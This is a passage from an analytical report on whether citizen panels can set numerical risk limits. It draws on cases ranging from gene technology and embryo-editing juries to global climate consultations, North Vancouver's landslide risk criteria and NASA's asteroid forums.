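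The panel thought that gene technology might bring benefits ranging from food that keeps longer to less world hunger. According to CSIRO (1999), Australia's national science agency, its main recommendation was an independent Gene Technology Office responsible for human health, ethics and environmental risk assessment. The Sydney Morning Herald reported that the panel called existing decision-making "inaccessible and open to bias" and wanted the new office to deliberate in public. A summary that Renouf (1999) circulated the same week adds that the office should have "commercially significant sanctions". newDemocracy, an Australian organisation that promotes citizen panels, lists two more demands. The panel wanted no new commercial releases of genetically modified food, and no unlabelled imports, until the office and a labelling system existed. It also wanted companies to pay a substantial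 licence fee to fund the regulator and buy insurance against the risk.

Labels let shoppers avoid food they are afraid to eat, but they do nothing for people affected by a gene that spreads from a field into wild plants. A halt on new crop releases gives scientists time to discover a harm before it becomes irreversible. However, the Australian panel would have ended the halt once the regulator and the labels were in place. Companies could then have applied to release new crops even if nobody had learned anything more about the danger.

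The insurance comes closest to a number, because an insurer has to multiply the probability of a harm by its cost. If a crop had a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, a fair premium would be $10,000 a year, before the insurer's expenses and profit. A harm that cost ten times as much but was ten times less likely would have the same premium, whereas the Dutch nuclear limit is stricter about larger accidents. If an insurer could not estimate the probability, it might refuse to cover the crop at any price, and the panel's fee would then have the effect of a ban.

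Some objections to gene technology have little to do with the probability of harm, so cutting the risk to one in a billion would not resolve them. A committee of the Parliament of Australia (1999) heard that many people see genetic engineering as immoral meddling with nature or "God's creation", and it noted that the 1999 panel had given ethical issues a high priority.

The members of these consensus conferences wrote their own questions, so they had more freedom than South Australia's jury on nuclear waste. They could have asked how likely an ecological disaster was and then stated the highest probability they would accept, but they asked for institutions instead. This only modestly supports the view that panels should not be asked for a number, because the experts could hardly have given them a reliable estimate to compare with a limit.

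### Two juries on editing human genes

In September 2022, 21 people with personal experience of genetic disease met for four days near Cambridge. They had to decide whether there were "any circumstances" in which the British government should consider changing the law to allow human embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. A person can pass such an edit on to all their descendants, so a mistake could be very hard to undo.

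According to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022), the organisers avoided most of this problem by assuming that editing would one day make the intended change every time, without altering any other part of the genome. They wanted the jury to concentrate on ethical and social issues. One juror asked "How can you be so certain?" in response to the experts' presentations.

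Jurors recorded safety among their concerns on each of the first two days. The facilitators then reorganised the jury's notes overnight and put the need to know that editing "can be done safely" in a column of wider concerns, separate from the column of things that jurors would want before a change in the law. The jurors agreed to this and drew their recommendations mainly from the second column. Most of the 15 recommendations are about fairness, consent, privacy and access to treatment, though the jury also asked for "Recognition of the potential for unintended consequences", regular reviews and public data on the results of editing, including its safety. The jurors had been told to assume that editing would be perfectly accurate, so they had no reason to say how often it may go wrong.

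The jurors were willing to use a numerical scale when the facilitators gave them one. After a first vote, some jurors complained that the word "any" made it difficult to answer no. The facilitators then switched to a scale from 0 to 10, with a description beside several of the points. On the third day, five jurors chose 9 or 10, and on the last day 13 did. Wellcome Connecting Science gives the final result as 17 to 4 in favour, but two of the four had chosen 6, which meant "leaning towards YES, with conditions". The scale worked because the jurors could see what the numbers meant, but it measured support for changing the law, so a score of 8 did not correspond to a level of risk.

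An Australian jury of 23 people had considered a more open question in June 2021: under what conditions might human genome editing be acceptable? *Genome Editing* (2021), a blog post that reproduces the jury's twelve interim recommendations, shows that most members supported more research on heritable editing. They wanted "stringent regulation and oversight" of research on embryos and meaningful public participation in any approval of heritable editing. Members also said they had needed more time and more witnesses critical of the technology.

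The jury's final position was that Australia should not allow heritable editing until there was more research "to assure safety and efficacy" and more public engagement, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Is human gene editing good for our health?* Unlike the halt that the 1999 panel wanted, this one depends on what researchers find out about safety, so someone would still have to decide how safe is safe enough. As with nuclear reactors, a regulator would need a very long record to confirm a strict limit from experience. It would take about 3,000 births without a serious error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, and about 300,000 for one in 100,000. Collecting those births would require the heritable editing that the jury wanted to delay, so researchers would have to rely on evidence from animals and laboratory embryos.

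### A worldwide vote on 2 °C

On 26 September 2009, ahead of a United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen, the project World Wide Views on Global Warming held 44 day-long meetings in 38 countries. The organisers wanted about 100 people at each meeting, with the same mix of ages, occupations and education as the local population. The Danish Board of Technology's *World Wide Views on Global Warming* (2009) reports that people with the least education were underrepresented in many countries. Participants received a 40-page booklet about climate change and the negotiations. At the meetings, they watched short videos, talked at tables of five to eight people and voted anonymously on 12 multiple-choice questions.

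The question closest to a risk limit was "What should be the long-term goal for limiting temperature increase?" The table gives the answers as percentages and leaves out people who did not know or did not wish to answer. The world figures come from World Wide Views' *A global citizen consultation on climate policy*.

| Long-term goal | World | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the pre-industrial level | 19 | 7 |
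| Limit warming to the current level | 34 | 36 |
| Limit warming to 2 °C | 35 | 52 |
| More than 2 °C is acceptable | 4 | 0 |
| No goal is necessary | 3 | 1 |

The organisers added the first three rows and reported that 88 per cent wanted to limit warming to 2 °C or less. They concluded that most participants seemed to have "a lower tolerance for temperature increases than most policy makers". An article in Truthout called the results the strongest measure so far of informed popular opinion worldwide.

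In *Comments on WWViews from a Viewpoint of an Expert of Climate Change*, Emori (2010) doubted that people who fully understood a neutral question would have agreed so closely on such strict goals. Emori studies climate risk at Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies and had no part in WWViews.

One reason for his doubt was that many answers were inconsistent. Even if greenhouse gas concentrations had stopped rising in 2009, the slow response of the oceans would have added about 0.5 °C of warming. To hold warming at its current level, people would have had to cut emissions below the amount nature absorbs and keep them there for hundreds or thousands of years. Anyone who chose that goal, or the pre-industrial level, should therefore have chosen the largest emissions cut offered for developed countries, more than 40 per cent by 2020. Worldwide, 53 per cent of participants chose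 one of those two goals, but only 31 per cent chose the largest cut. In Japan, the figures were 43 and 7 per cent.

Emori also thought the choice of answers might have pushed people towards strict goals. A participant might want to aim for 2 °C but accept slightly more if the cuts proved too difficult. No answer fitted this view, and "a larger increase than 2 degrees" could be read as accepting any amount of warming. He would have offered finer steps around 2 °C and dropped the two strictest goals as unrealistic. But dropping them would also have influenced the result. Nearly half the participants in Malawi and almost a third in the Maldives chose the pre-industrial level, and people whose country may disappear under the sea can reasonably want to record that preference even if it can't be met.

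The timing of the vote is a more serious problem. Participants chose a goal just after a video told them that 2 °C was the proposed target, and most of the material on the cost of cutting emissions came later in the day. Emori suspected that many who chose 2 °C were endorsing the proposal without weighing the harm from warming against the cost of preventing it.

In June 2015, the organisers consulted about 10,000 people in 75 countries before the Paris climate conference. This time 64 per cent said that the agreement should "do whatever it takes" to limit warming to 2 °C. Like the British nuclear waste panel's remark that cost cannot be an issue, this answer expresses a strong commitment, but officials cannot tell from it how much risk remains acceptable.

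### What a temperature target leaves open

A temperature target limits how warm the planet may become, whereas a risk limit applies to the probability of a harm. To turn a temperature target into a risk limit, someone must decide how confident people should be of meeting the target, and estimate how likely the harm is if the world meets it and if it does not.

Scientists do not know exactly how much warming a given quantity of greenhouse gas will cause, so any plan to stay below 2 °C could fail. At the time of the 2009 vote, experts attached different probabilities to this target. Emori explains that the cuts of 25 to 40 per cent on the ballot matched an emissions path with about a 50 per cent chance of keeping long-term warming to 2 °C. Slides by the climate scientist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, posted by the United Nations, show a global budget of 750 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between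 2010 and 2050, which would give a 67 per cent chance. The 58 per cent of participants who voted for cuts of 25 to 40 per cent were therefore supporting a plan with about an even chance of missing the 2 °C target. The 12 questions did not cover whether participants found those odds acceptable.

The choice of probability greatly affects how much people may emit. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, estimated how much carbon dioxide the world could emit from the start of 2020 and still have various chances of keeping warming below 2 °C. Raising the chance from 50 to 67 per cent reduced this budget by 200 billion tonnes, or about five years of emissions at the rate of the time.

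Even a plan that was certain to meet the target would not necessarily make a catastrophe unlikely. The overall probability of a harm is:

P(harm) = P(below 2 °C) × P(harm if below) + P(above 2 °C) × P(harm if above)

Suppose that a large ice sheet has a 5 per cent chance of irreversible collapse if warming stays below 2 °C and a 30 per cent chance if it does not (both figures are invented). With a 50 per cent chance of meeting the 2 °C target, the probability of collapse is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 17.5 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for higher chances of meeting the target.

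| Chance of staying below 2 °C | IPCC budget from 2020 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | Chance of collapse in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,350 | 17.5% |
| 67% | 1,150 | 13.3% |
| 83% | 900 | 9.3% |
| 99% | No figure given | 5.3% |

The IPCC's carbon budgets go up to an 83 per cent chance of staying below 2 °C. Calculating a budget for 99 per cent would require knowing how the climate behaves in the most extreme cases, which scientists understand least. The example is also simplified, because a smaller budget would mean less warming above 2 °C if the plan failed, which would probably lower the 30 per cent figure too.

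In this example, a panel that would tolerate no more than a 1 per cent chance of collapse would need a target below 2 °C, because making governments more certain to meet the 2 °C target would not reduce the risk enough. A panel that would tolerate 15 per cent could keep the 2 °C target but would have to reject the plan with even odds. Citizens who vote for "2 °C" could hold either view.

Emori wanted organisers to ask more directly about such judgements, including what probability of serious harm people would accept and how much they would pay from their household budgets to prevent it. He recognised that these questions would impose the questioner's idea of what the climate problem is. If there was enough time, citizens could choose the questions themselves. Otherwise, organisers could repeat the survey with different groups and framings to see whether the answers changed.

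One practical advantage of physical targets is that people can check them. Governments can estimate a country's emissions every year from the fuel it burns, and scientists can measure the temperature, although once they measure 2 °C of warming, it is too late to stay below it. But nobody can observe whether a plan had a 67 per cent chance of success. If warming stopped at 1.9 °C, the plan might have been safe or the world might have been lucky.

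### Assemblies that received their targets

President Emmanuel Macron announced the French Citizens' Convention for Climate in April 2019, and CESE, an advisory council that represents social and economic groups, organised it. The convention's 150 members, drawn by lot, had to find ways to cut France's emissions by at least 40 per cent between 1990 and 2030 "in a spirit of social justice", according to CESE's *Après 8 mois de travail, la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020). CESE recorded that the 40 per cent figure was already in the question members heard in a welcoming speech in October 2019. A member of the council later told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the president's commission also included the goal of carbon neutrality by 2050.

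Pech and Pisani-Ferry (2020), in *Convention citoyenne pour le climat*, count 149 proposals from seven sessions. Some contained numbers, such as a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres per hour instead of 130. These numbers concern how to meet France's emissions target, which is itself very different from a limit on catastrophic risk. France produces only about 1 per cent of the world's emissions, so cutting them by 50 per cent instead of 40 would hardly change the probability of a global disaster. A national target mostly reflects a judgement about how much of the work each country should do.

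The convention came closest to addressing tipping points, where a gradual change sets off an abrupt or irreversible one, when it proposed making "ecocide" a crime. This would cover anyone who knowingly caused serious ecological damage that helped push the world past its "planetary boundaries". Scientists led by Johan Rockström had proposed nine such boundaries in 2009 to keep humanity at a safe distance from dangerous environmental changes. The boundary for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, which the atmosphere passed in the late 1980s. The scientists did not know exactly where the dangerous thresholds were, so they set the boundaries at the cautious end of the range of possible values. By using these boundaries, the convention adopted the scientists' value judgement about how cautious to be.

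Climate Assembly UK worked in much the same way. Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned it, and in 2020 its 108 members considered how Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050, a target made law the year before. One group discussed air travel using scenarios prepared by experts, and supported letting passenger numbers grow by 25 to 50 per cent by 2050. Of the topics the assembly considered, nuclear power was the closest to a rare catastrophic risk. About a third of members agreed that it should be part of the plan, and 46 per cent disagreed. The main objections included cost, safety and waste. The organisers did not ask opponents what probability of an accident would have changed their minds.

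Both assemblies reverse the division of work that Xiyue proposes for AI. Politicians had already chosen the targets, and citizens had to work out policies on heating, transport and food. Because those politicians were elected, this is compatible with the weaker claim that citizens need only authorise whoever sets a limit. But it provides no evidence about whether an assembly could have chosen a sensible target itself.

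### Why the climate panels used numbers

Climate panels chose numbers when organisers gave them a list of options, while the gene technology panels had no list of risk limits and wrote conditions instead. Climate panels also had familiar units, such as degrees and tonnes, and particular figures that governments had been negotiating over for years. Gene technology had no equivalent, so anyone who wanted to limit its dangers would first have had to decide whether to count sick people, damaged ecosystems or altered genes.

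The rules for reaching a decision also differed. World Wide Views counted individual votes, so it could report a result even when participants disagreed. The Australian panel of 1999 looked for points that all 14 members could support. If each member had preferred a different probability, they could still have agreed on an independent regulator, each hoping it would be as strict as they wanted. Juries that vote may also require broad agreement. According to The Living Library, a jury on new genetic techniques in European farming included only recommendations that at least 75 per cent of its members supported. It would be hard to get that much support for a numerical limit unless the organisers used the median of the members' answers.

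Participants in World Wide Views also proposed some numbers that were not among the options they were given. Near the end of the day, each table wrote a recommendation in its own words. One in Massachusetts wrote "1.5 degrees Celsius or bust!", and one in the Maldives wanted carbon dioxide below 350 parts per million. Lay people will evidently volunteer a numerical limit if they have one in mind. However, the booklet had already mentioned 1.5 °C as a goal of small island states, and scientists and campaigners were already promoting 350 parts per million. Nobody was campaigning for a one in 10,000 limit on ecological disasters from modified crops, so a gene technology panel that wanted a number would have had to invent it.

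## A residents' panel that recommended numerical limits for landslides

In April 2008, eight residents of the District of North Vancouver, in western Canada, recommended two numerical limits on the yearly risk of death from natural hazards. The district council adopted both in 2009. Other governments already had such limits, and the district had been using them since 2005, so the residents, unlike the gene technology panels, did not have to invent a number.

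### The landslide and the task force

About 84,000 people live in the district, on steep ground between the Coast Mountains and the Pacific. From the 1950s to the 1970s, builders there often levelled plots by pushing loose soil over the edge of a slope, which left many houses on ground that can slide after heavy rain. Early on 19 January 2005, a slope in the Berkley neighbourhood gave way. The slide destroyed two homes at the bottom, killed Eliza Kuttner and seriously injured her husband. The provincial coroner later called landslides in the area "predictable and preventable".

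Engineers could estimate the danger to each house, but could not say which houses were too dangerous. VanDine recalls in *Evolution of Landslide Hazard and Risk Assessments in Canada* that British Columbia expected engineers and geologists to say whether land was safe from landslides, while "no one could or would tell them what was considered to be safe". Their professional association decided that defining levels of safety was not an engineer's job. Its guidelines left the choice to local or provincial government, which should first consider "a range of social values". Advocates of citizen-set limits make the same distinction between estimating a risk and setting a limit on it.

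In the meantime, the district used limits from abroad. Its consultants, BGC Engineering, compared their estimates with Hong Kong's limit for existing development, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, and found 43 properties above it.

The district formed its Natural Hazards Task Force in October 2007 and asked it to recommend the tolerable level of risk to life. Tappenden (2014), in *The district of North Vancouver's landslide management strategy*, counts six men and two women among the volunteers, including at least four engineers and an engineering geologist. The district chose them partly for their technical backgrounds and invited some community associations to take part so that members would come from different areas. The task force was therefore very unlike a randomly selected jury, and its members were lay people only in that they took part as residents rather than as the district's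 advisers.

They heard specialists on natural hazards, risk models, ways of reducing risk, finance and law, and read about the limits in Britain, Hong Kong and Australia. They also consulted other residents, about 30 of whom came to an open house in November and about 20 to a public meeting in December. Residents raised the cost of making existing houses safer and the effect on property values, and pointed out that some owners might want to accept more risk than others. But an owner at the top of a slope can't make that choice alone, because a slide that starts in her garden may hit the house below, as happened in 2005.

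### Two limits and an engineering alternative

The task force recommended a maximum yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 for existing development and one in 100,000 for new development. Fiona Dercole, the district's public safety manager, explained the two limits in a 2008 conference paper, *Landslide risk management in the District of North Vancouver*. She wrote that it is generally easier to reduce the risk to a new house because the builder can still change its location and design. The difference between the limits therefore reflects what is practicable, and nobody argued that people in old houses deserve less protection. This fits Fischhoff's point that people choose between options, not between levels of risk.

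The council asked its staff to work out how to apply the limits. It received the resulting report, *Natural Hazards Risk Tolerance Criteria* (Dercole, 2009), in November 2009 and endorsed the policy on 16 November. VanDine confirms that North Vancouver was the first Canadian municipality to formally adopt a limit on individual risk from landslides.

Under the policy, the district may require anyone who applies to build or subdivide land to meet one of two tests. The table gives the values for each.

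| Type of application | Highest yearly risk of death | Or lowest factor of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging a building's floor area by up to 25% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 |
| New development, or enlarging by more than 25% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 |

The factor of safety is the strength of the soil divided by the stress on it, so a slope with a factor of 1 is about to slide. There are separate tests for earthquakes. A qualified engineer or geologist decides which method suits the site, so a builder can satisfy the policy without anyone estimating a probability of death. The two methods can disagree because the factor of safety depends only on the slope, while the risk of death also depends on whether the debris would reach the house and how often people are at home.

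Whichever method the engineer uses, the applicant must also show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Dercole wanted engineers to present the options for reducing the risk along with their approximate costs and benefits. As written, the policy applies ALARP to both tiers, but the summary table on the District of North Vancouver's web page *Risk tolerance* applies it only to the looser limit.

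The task force had proposed the looser limit for existing development, but the policy's wording applies it to owners who want a modest enlargement, so an owner who doesn't apply for a permit doesn't have to meet it. The district dealt with the most dangerous existing houses separately. Its lawyers gave it another reason to want an official number, which was that courts generally protect a council from liability for genuine policy decisions but not for decisions that staff make case by case.

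### Applying a limit to real houses

The North Vancouver limit does well on one test of a meaningful number because engineers could check whether a house met it. They studied eight slopes with about 547 properties and made detailed estimates for 322 of the properties. In the final count, 44 properties had an estimated risk above one in 10,000 per year, and 41 of those were at the foot of the Berkley slope. The district coloured the 44 properties red on public maps.

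The district then bought eight properties near the 2005 landslide at full market value, demolished the houses and turned the land into a park. It also extended the storm sewers and asked some 40 households at the top of the slope to connect their drains to them. These measures reduced the number of red properties from 44 to 16. Seven owners uphill had to clear away loose soil and decaying walls, with some help from the district, to protect the remaining 16. Afterwards, no property in the areas studied had an estimated risk above the limit.

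The residents' main dispute was about the estimates. People at the top of the slopes, who might have to pay for the work, tended to argue that the engineers had overstated the danger, while people at the bottom, whom a slide could kill, argued that the engineers had understated it. Even a limit that everyone accepts does not prevent such disputes, because a homeowner who wants a different result can challenge the estimate instead.

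Much of this work happened before the task force reported. The district had already spent public money and imposed duties on homeowners using a limit of one in 10,000. If the residents had recommended one in 100,000 for existing houses, some neighbours who had just been told they were safe enough could have been above the limit again.

### What the residents added

Dercole writes that the limits used abroad were "the starting point for discussion, and, ultimately, are the criteria proposed". Britain, Hong Kong and Australia all used the same pair of figures, so the task force saw no disagreement among its three examples. It had looked for places with similar legal systems, which was sensible for a council worried about lawsuits. But including the Dutch ceiling of one in a million for industrial hazards in the briefing would have shown members that another government had chosen differently.

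VanDine traces the Hong Kong figures to a 1998 report by consultants, so they did not come from a public exercise either. The consultants found that no government had established limits for landslides. They reviewed the limits for hazardous installations, railways and dams, and saw little reason to treat a natural hazard differently where the government was granting permission to build. North Vancouver's residents therefore endorsed a number that specialists had adapted from industrial safety.

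Tappenden describes the district's provisional limit as a single figure, one in 10,000, so the residents added to local practice by recommending a stricter limit for new buildings. Such a limit was standard abroad.

Their reasons are harder to assess. Dercole defended the limit of one in 10,000 by comparing it with the average Canadian's risk of dying in a car crash, which many people consider acceptable. BGC Engineering had already noticed that the two figures matched, but called this a coincidence. The comparison is a reason to think the limit is tolerable, but nobody derived the number from it. Tappenden also objects that people have more control over their driving than over a landslide, which would support a stricter limit.

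The task force's survey is only weak evidence of popular support for the limits, because just 90 people in a district of 84,000 answered, 78 online and 12 at the open house. Of these, 72 per cent, or about 65 people, placed the tolerable yearly risk between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The published results group the answers as follows.

| Tolerable yearly risk of death | Share of respondents |
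|---|---|
| 1 in 600 to 1 in 3,700 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 72% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 14% |

The middle group covers a tenfold range, with the limit for new development at the lower end and the limit for existing development at the upper end. The 86 per cent of respondents who would tolerate a risk of one in 100,000 or more should be content with the limit for new development. Fewer may be content with the limit for existing development, because someone in the middle group who chose one in 50,000 would find one in 10,000 five times too high. Depending on how the answers were spread within the group, the share content with this looser limit could be anywhere from 14 to 86 per cent.

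The survey also gave respondents other risks for comparison, including death by poisoning (about one in 20,000 per year) and death in a car crash (about one in 10,000). Both fall in the range that most people chose. Respondents may have found the comparisons useful, or they may have picked a number near the examples, as some people did when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction.

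Even so, the result is evidence against the fear that lay people will demand zero risk after a disaster. Less than three years after a neighbour's death, most respondents named a risk above zero that regulators elsewhere would recognise as reasonable, and some would have tolerated a higher one. The task force did not demand zero risk either, but so many of its members were engineers that its recommendation is weak evidence about lay judgement.

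### Tappenden's evaluation

Tappenden judged the task force by whether its members were representative, involved early, well informed and able to affect the decision. It did best on affecting the decision, since the council adopted its figures. Tappenden also praised the range of information that members received, but found the group too male and too technical. The public meetings and the survey may have offset this a little.

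The most serious criticism is that the district involved residents only after it had decided that it wanted a number, although it had not yet adopted a permanent limit. Tappenden was not surprised that residents given this task recommended the figures already in use. The name "Natural Hazards Task Force" also implied that nature was to blame, although people had piled soil at the top of the Berkley slope, let retaining walls decay and allowed water to run over the edge. Kuttner's family sued the district and the current and former owners of the property where the slide began, and the parties settled in January 2009. Tappenden thinks that if the task force's members had been free to examine the human causes, they might have made a very different recommendation, perhaps about past building practices and what owners do to their land.

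This is a practical case of Wynne's objection. A resident might tolerate a risk of one in 10,000 from a slope that nobody had touched, but not from one that a neighbour had overloaded. However, the district had to decide which houses needed work, and a review of old building practices would not have given it a cutoff. The residents could have discussed the causes first and then the limit.

Tappenden believes the process "no doubt" made the limits more legitimate and easier for the public to accept. The evidence is indirect because Tappenden worked from public documents, and suggested that future researchers interview the task force and other residents. The district did publish its estimates without an outcry, and in 2011 it won a United Nations award for reducing disaster risk.

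### The same figures from experts

Squamish, another community in British Columbia, reached the same numbers without a residents' panel. A developer wanted to build about 750 homes on the Cheekye Fan, a spread of old landslide debris below Mount Garibaldi. In the worst case, 5.5 million cubic metres of rock and mud could come down the mountain and leave people very little time to escape. In 2015, the province, the district and the Squamish Nation, whose members have three villages on the fan, appointed four specialists to review landslide limits used around the world. Their report is *Cheekye River (Ch'kay Stakw) and Fan Landslide Risk Tolerance Criteria* (Clague, Hungr and colleagues, 2015).

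The Squamish Chief reported that the specialists recommended the Hong Kong limits of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. But the geologist John Clague told the two governments that it was "ultimately your responsibility" to decide how much risk to tolerate. Gibby Jacob, a hereditary chief of the Squamish Nation, said that families living on the fan, including his own, would not move. A limit on yearly risk can show that those families need protection, but it can't reflect why they find leaving unacceptable.

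Canmore, a town in Alberta, also borrowed North Vancouver's limits after floods and debris flows in 2013. In 2014 it organised focus groups of residents to help plan protective works, and in 2016 it approved a permanent policy. BGC Engineering, a consulting firm, assessed the hazards in both North Vancouver and Canmore. The Cowichan Valley Regional District's *Natural Hazard Risk Tolerance Policy* also draws on the firm's 2019 recommendations.

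Residents and experts started from the same foreign figures, so their agreement is weak evidence that either group judged well. It is better evidence that a local panel can examine an existing limit and endorse it. To learn whether residents would choose the same number by themselves, the district would have had to ask a second group before telling it what Hong Kong did.

### Why the task was manageable

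Landslides threaten particular houses, so the district could identify the people at risk and invite them to meetings. It could also tell taxpayers what protection would cost. Survey respondents were told that spending $600,000 a year on natural hazards would raise taxes by 1 per cent, and most wanted the district to spend no more than $1 million. The British panel that wrote "Cost cannot be an issue" about nuclear waste had no comparable figure for the cost to taxpayers.

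The engineers' models mattered just as much, because a resident could look up the estimate for her own house and compare it with the limit. Without such estimates, one in 10,000 would have been a principle that no one could apply to particular houses. Other governments had used the same limits for years, so members could ask how the limits worked in practice before recommending them.

The task force also considered each person's risk of death separately, which made the comparison with driving possible. No everyday risk provides a similar comparison for an accident that kills 1,000 people at once. The consulting engineers also raised societal risk, but North Vancouver did not set a limit on it. Its limits therefore do not cap the number of deaths in a single landslide, or the total if a whole population faced the same risk.

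Canmore adopted a societal limit, using an F-N curve from the 1998 Hong Kong report. The consultants who drew the curve had strongly recommended that Hong Kong treat it only as a guideline, but Canmore's town government made it binding. VanDine describes the town's focus groups as helping with plans for protection, not as choosing the curve.

### Earthquakes, floods and asteroids

The Bay of Plenty Regional Council in New Zealand tried a looser form of consultation when it was revising its planning policy on natural hazards. The council needed to separate acceptable, tolerable and intolerable risks, and Kilvington and Saunders (2015) report in *I can live with this* that it thought it could not do this without the public. From January to May 2014 it ran a project called "I can live with this risk" to learn how communities felt about natural hazards. Planners could then weigh the response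 alongside technical advice on the thresholds. The council kept the final decision, so this case supports asking residents about tolerable risk more than letting them set the limit.

In November 2014, a network of American universities and science museums held two day-long forums for NASA, which wanted the public's views on its asteroid programme. The organisers chose 98 people in Phoenix and 88 in Boston to reflect the population of each state, and limited the number who were already active in space exploration. In one session, participants considered asteroids of different sizes and could choose one or more responses from a list that included preparing people on the ground, ramming the asteroid with a spacecraft, setting off a nuclear explosion and doing nothing.

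About half the participants considered an asteroid that could hit in 20 years and devastate a continent, and the others considered a "planet-killer" due at the same time. The organisers then changed the odds. The table uses results from *Informing NASA’s Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) and lists the odds in the order each group heard them.

| Possible damage | Chance of impact | Chose no action | Chose a nuclear explosion |
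|---|---|---|---|
| Continental | 50% | 2.2% | 73.3% |
| Continental | 10% | 21.1% | 41.1% |
| Global | 10% | 6.4% | 70.2% |
| Global | 50% | 6.4% | 74.5% |

For the continental disaster, about 17 more people out of 90 chose to do nothing when the chance of impact fell from 50 to 10 per cent. Some may have wanted to wait rather than accept the danger, since "study more" was the most common suggestion participants wrote in for the distant threats. For the global disaster, the same difference in odds hardly changed the answers.

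Sunstein might call the second result probability neglect, but the votes are also consistent with a sensible limit on risk. Someone who would tolerate only a one in a million chance of a global catastrophe should act whether the chance is 10 per cent or 50 per cent, because both are far above that limit. The order of the questions may also have affected the votes, because the odds fell from one question to the next for one group and rose for the other.

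Tomblin and colleagues warn against treating the votes as the views of the American public. The organisers also never offered odds below 10 per cent, which is a larger obstacle to finding a limit. A 10 per cent chance over 20 years is about one in 200 per year. Someone who expected to die in a global impact would therefore face about 50 times the risk that North Vancouver allows under its looser limit. The organisers would have had to keep lowering the odds, and give the cost of each response, to find out when participants would stop paying for protection.

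## Turning citizens' judgements into a number

North Vancouver's residents had existing limits to borrow, which a panel on a newer danger would lack. One compromise is for citizens to explain in ordinary terms how much danger they would accept, and for analysts to work out which probability that implies.

### Citizens judge, analysts compute

*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, is an early case for combining analysis with deliberation, in what the committee called an "analytic-deliberative process". The committee considered both parts equally important and did not want citizens and analysts to work separately. The chapter *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* calls it a misunderstanding to think that deliberation starts once the analysis is complete.

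California tried separating them. When the state's environmental agency set out to rank environmental risks, it gave analysis and deliberation to different committees that would meet only towards the end. Participants objected that the technical committees might never examine whether some groups bore more of the risk than others. The agency changed the design, and its analysts paid more attention to fairness. (The governor later distanced himself from the findings.)

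Renn, Webler and colleagues (1993), in *Public participation in decision making*, proposed a procedure with a clearer division of labour:

1. **Interest groups supply the criteria.** Staff interview the groups involved and list every outcome that any of them cares about. The groups do not have to agree on the list.
2. **Experts supply the estimates.** They judge how each option would affect each outcome, using a "group Delphi", in which they answer individually, discuss their differences and answer again. Staff write up the estimates and film scientists who still disagree.
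3. **Citizens judge the options.** A panel, often chosen at random, watches the films or questions the experts, asks for more analysis if it wants any, and recommends a decision.

Ideally, the agency has promised beforehand to follow the recommendation if it can. Western European organisers used the procedure in national policy debates and to choose sites for waste facilities, but in 1996 the National Academies thought its record was too short to recommend it with confidence. The procedure also produces a choice among options rather than a risk limit. An organiser could adapt it by offering different limits as the options and asking the experts what each would cost and how many deaths it would prevent.

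A Florida power company looking for a coal plant site in 1989 came closer to having analysts calculate from other people's judgements. An advisory group of community leaders and a group of company staff each chose and weighted criteria, and the staff then moved their judgements closer to the leaders'. Consultants used the results to narrow 172 possible areas to one preferred site and two alternates. The leaders had added a criterion that the company's experts had left out, that the plant should be near land people had already disturbed, and it strongly influenced the choice. Without it, equally careful calculations might have led to a different site.

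Officials may have reasons to keep citizens from setting the weights. Renn et al. noted in *Citizen Panels for Hazard Management* that officials may resist early participation because citizens worried about their health might recommend expensive programmes that achieve relatively little.

### Three ways to convert a judgement

In the most familiar method, the panel picks a danger its members already live with and decides how the new one should compare. Analysts look up the familiar risk, restate it for the same harm, period and exposed people as the new one, and apply the panel's factor. If members want a chemical plant to be ten times safer for its neighbours than driving, and driving kills one person in 10,000 each year, the limit is one in 100,000 a year.

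A panel can also compare the new danger with a person's total risk of dying. According to Porter and Morgenstern, a landslide risk of one in 10,000 raises the average Canadian's yearly chance of dying by 1.8 per cent, and a risk of one in 1,000 raises it by 18 per cent. Members who would accept an increase of 1 per cent are therefore choosing a limit of about one in 18,000. But somebody has to decide whose risk to use. A healthy ten-year-old is much less likely to die this year than the average Canadian, so 1 per cent of the child's risk would be a far stricter limit.

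With the trade-off method, the organiser holds the benefit fixed and varies the risk until each member's answer changes. A member might refuse a plant that lowers her electricity bill by $200 a year if it brings a one in 10,000 yearly risk of death, but accept it at one in 100,000. Her limit for that benefit lies between the two. The organiser then repeats the questions with a saving of $400 a year. If her limit stays the same, she may not be weighing risk against benefit, and analysts should not assume in their calculations that she is.

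A trade-off also depends on which options people can imagine. Chlorine kills germs in drinking water but reacts with natural substances to form chemicals that can cause cancer. When the US Environmental Protection Agency asked interest groups to negotiate rules on these chemicals, it described the problem as a choice between the risk of cancer and the risk of infection. Some negotiators rejected that description because a water company could remove the natural substances first and then use less chlorine. The National Academies report that the group never settled on one description of the problem. It did agree on what a good solution should achieve, and eventually proposed both a limit on the chemicals and a rule to prevent them from forming.

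The third method is to offer ready-made bands. The Australian Geomechanics Society, a body for engineers and geologists, divides the yearly risk of death from landslides into five, as Porter and Morgenstern show:

| Yearly risk of death for the person most at risk | Label |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Very high |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | High |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Moderate |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Low |
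| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |

The panel chooses the highest band it can tolerate, and the top of that band becomes the limit. A panel that tolerates "moderate" risk has chosen a limit of one in 10,000. This is the easiest method for members because they only have to tell neighbouring bands apart. It also gives the most influence to whoever drew up the bands. Calling the third band "high" would probably lead some members to choose the fourth, which is ten times stricter. A panel that wanted a limit of one in a billion could not choose it from this table, because everything below one in a million is in the same band.

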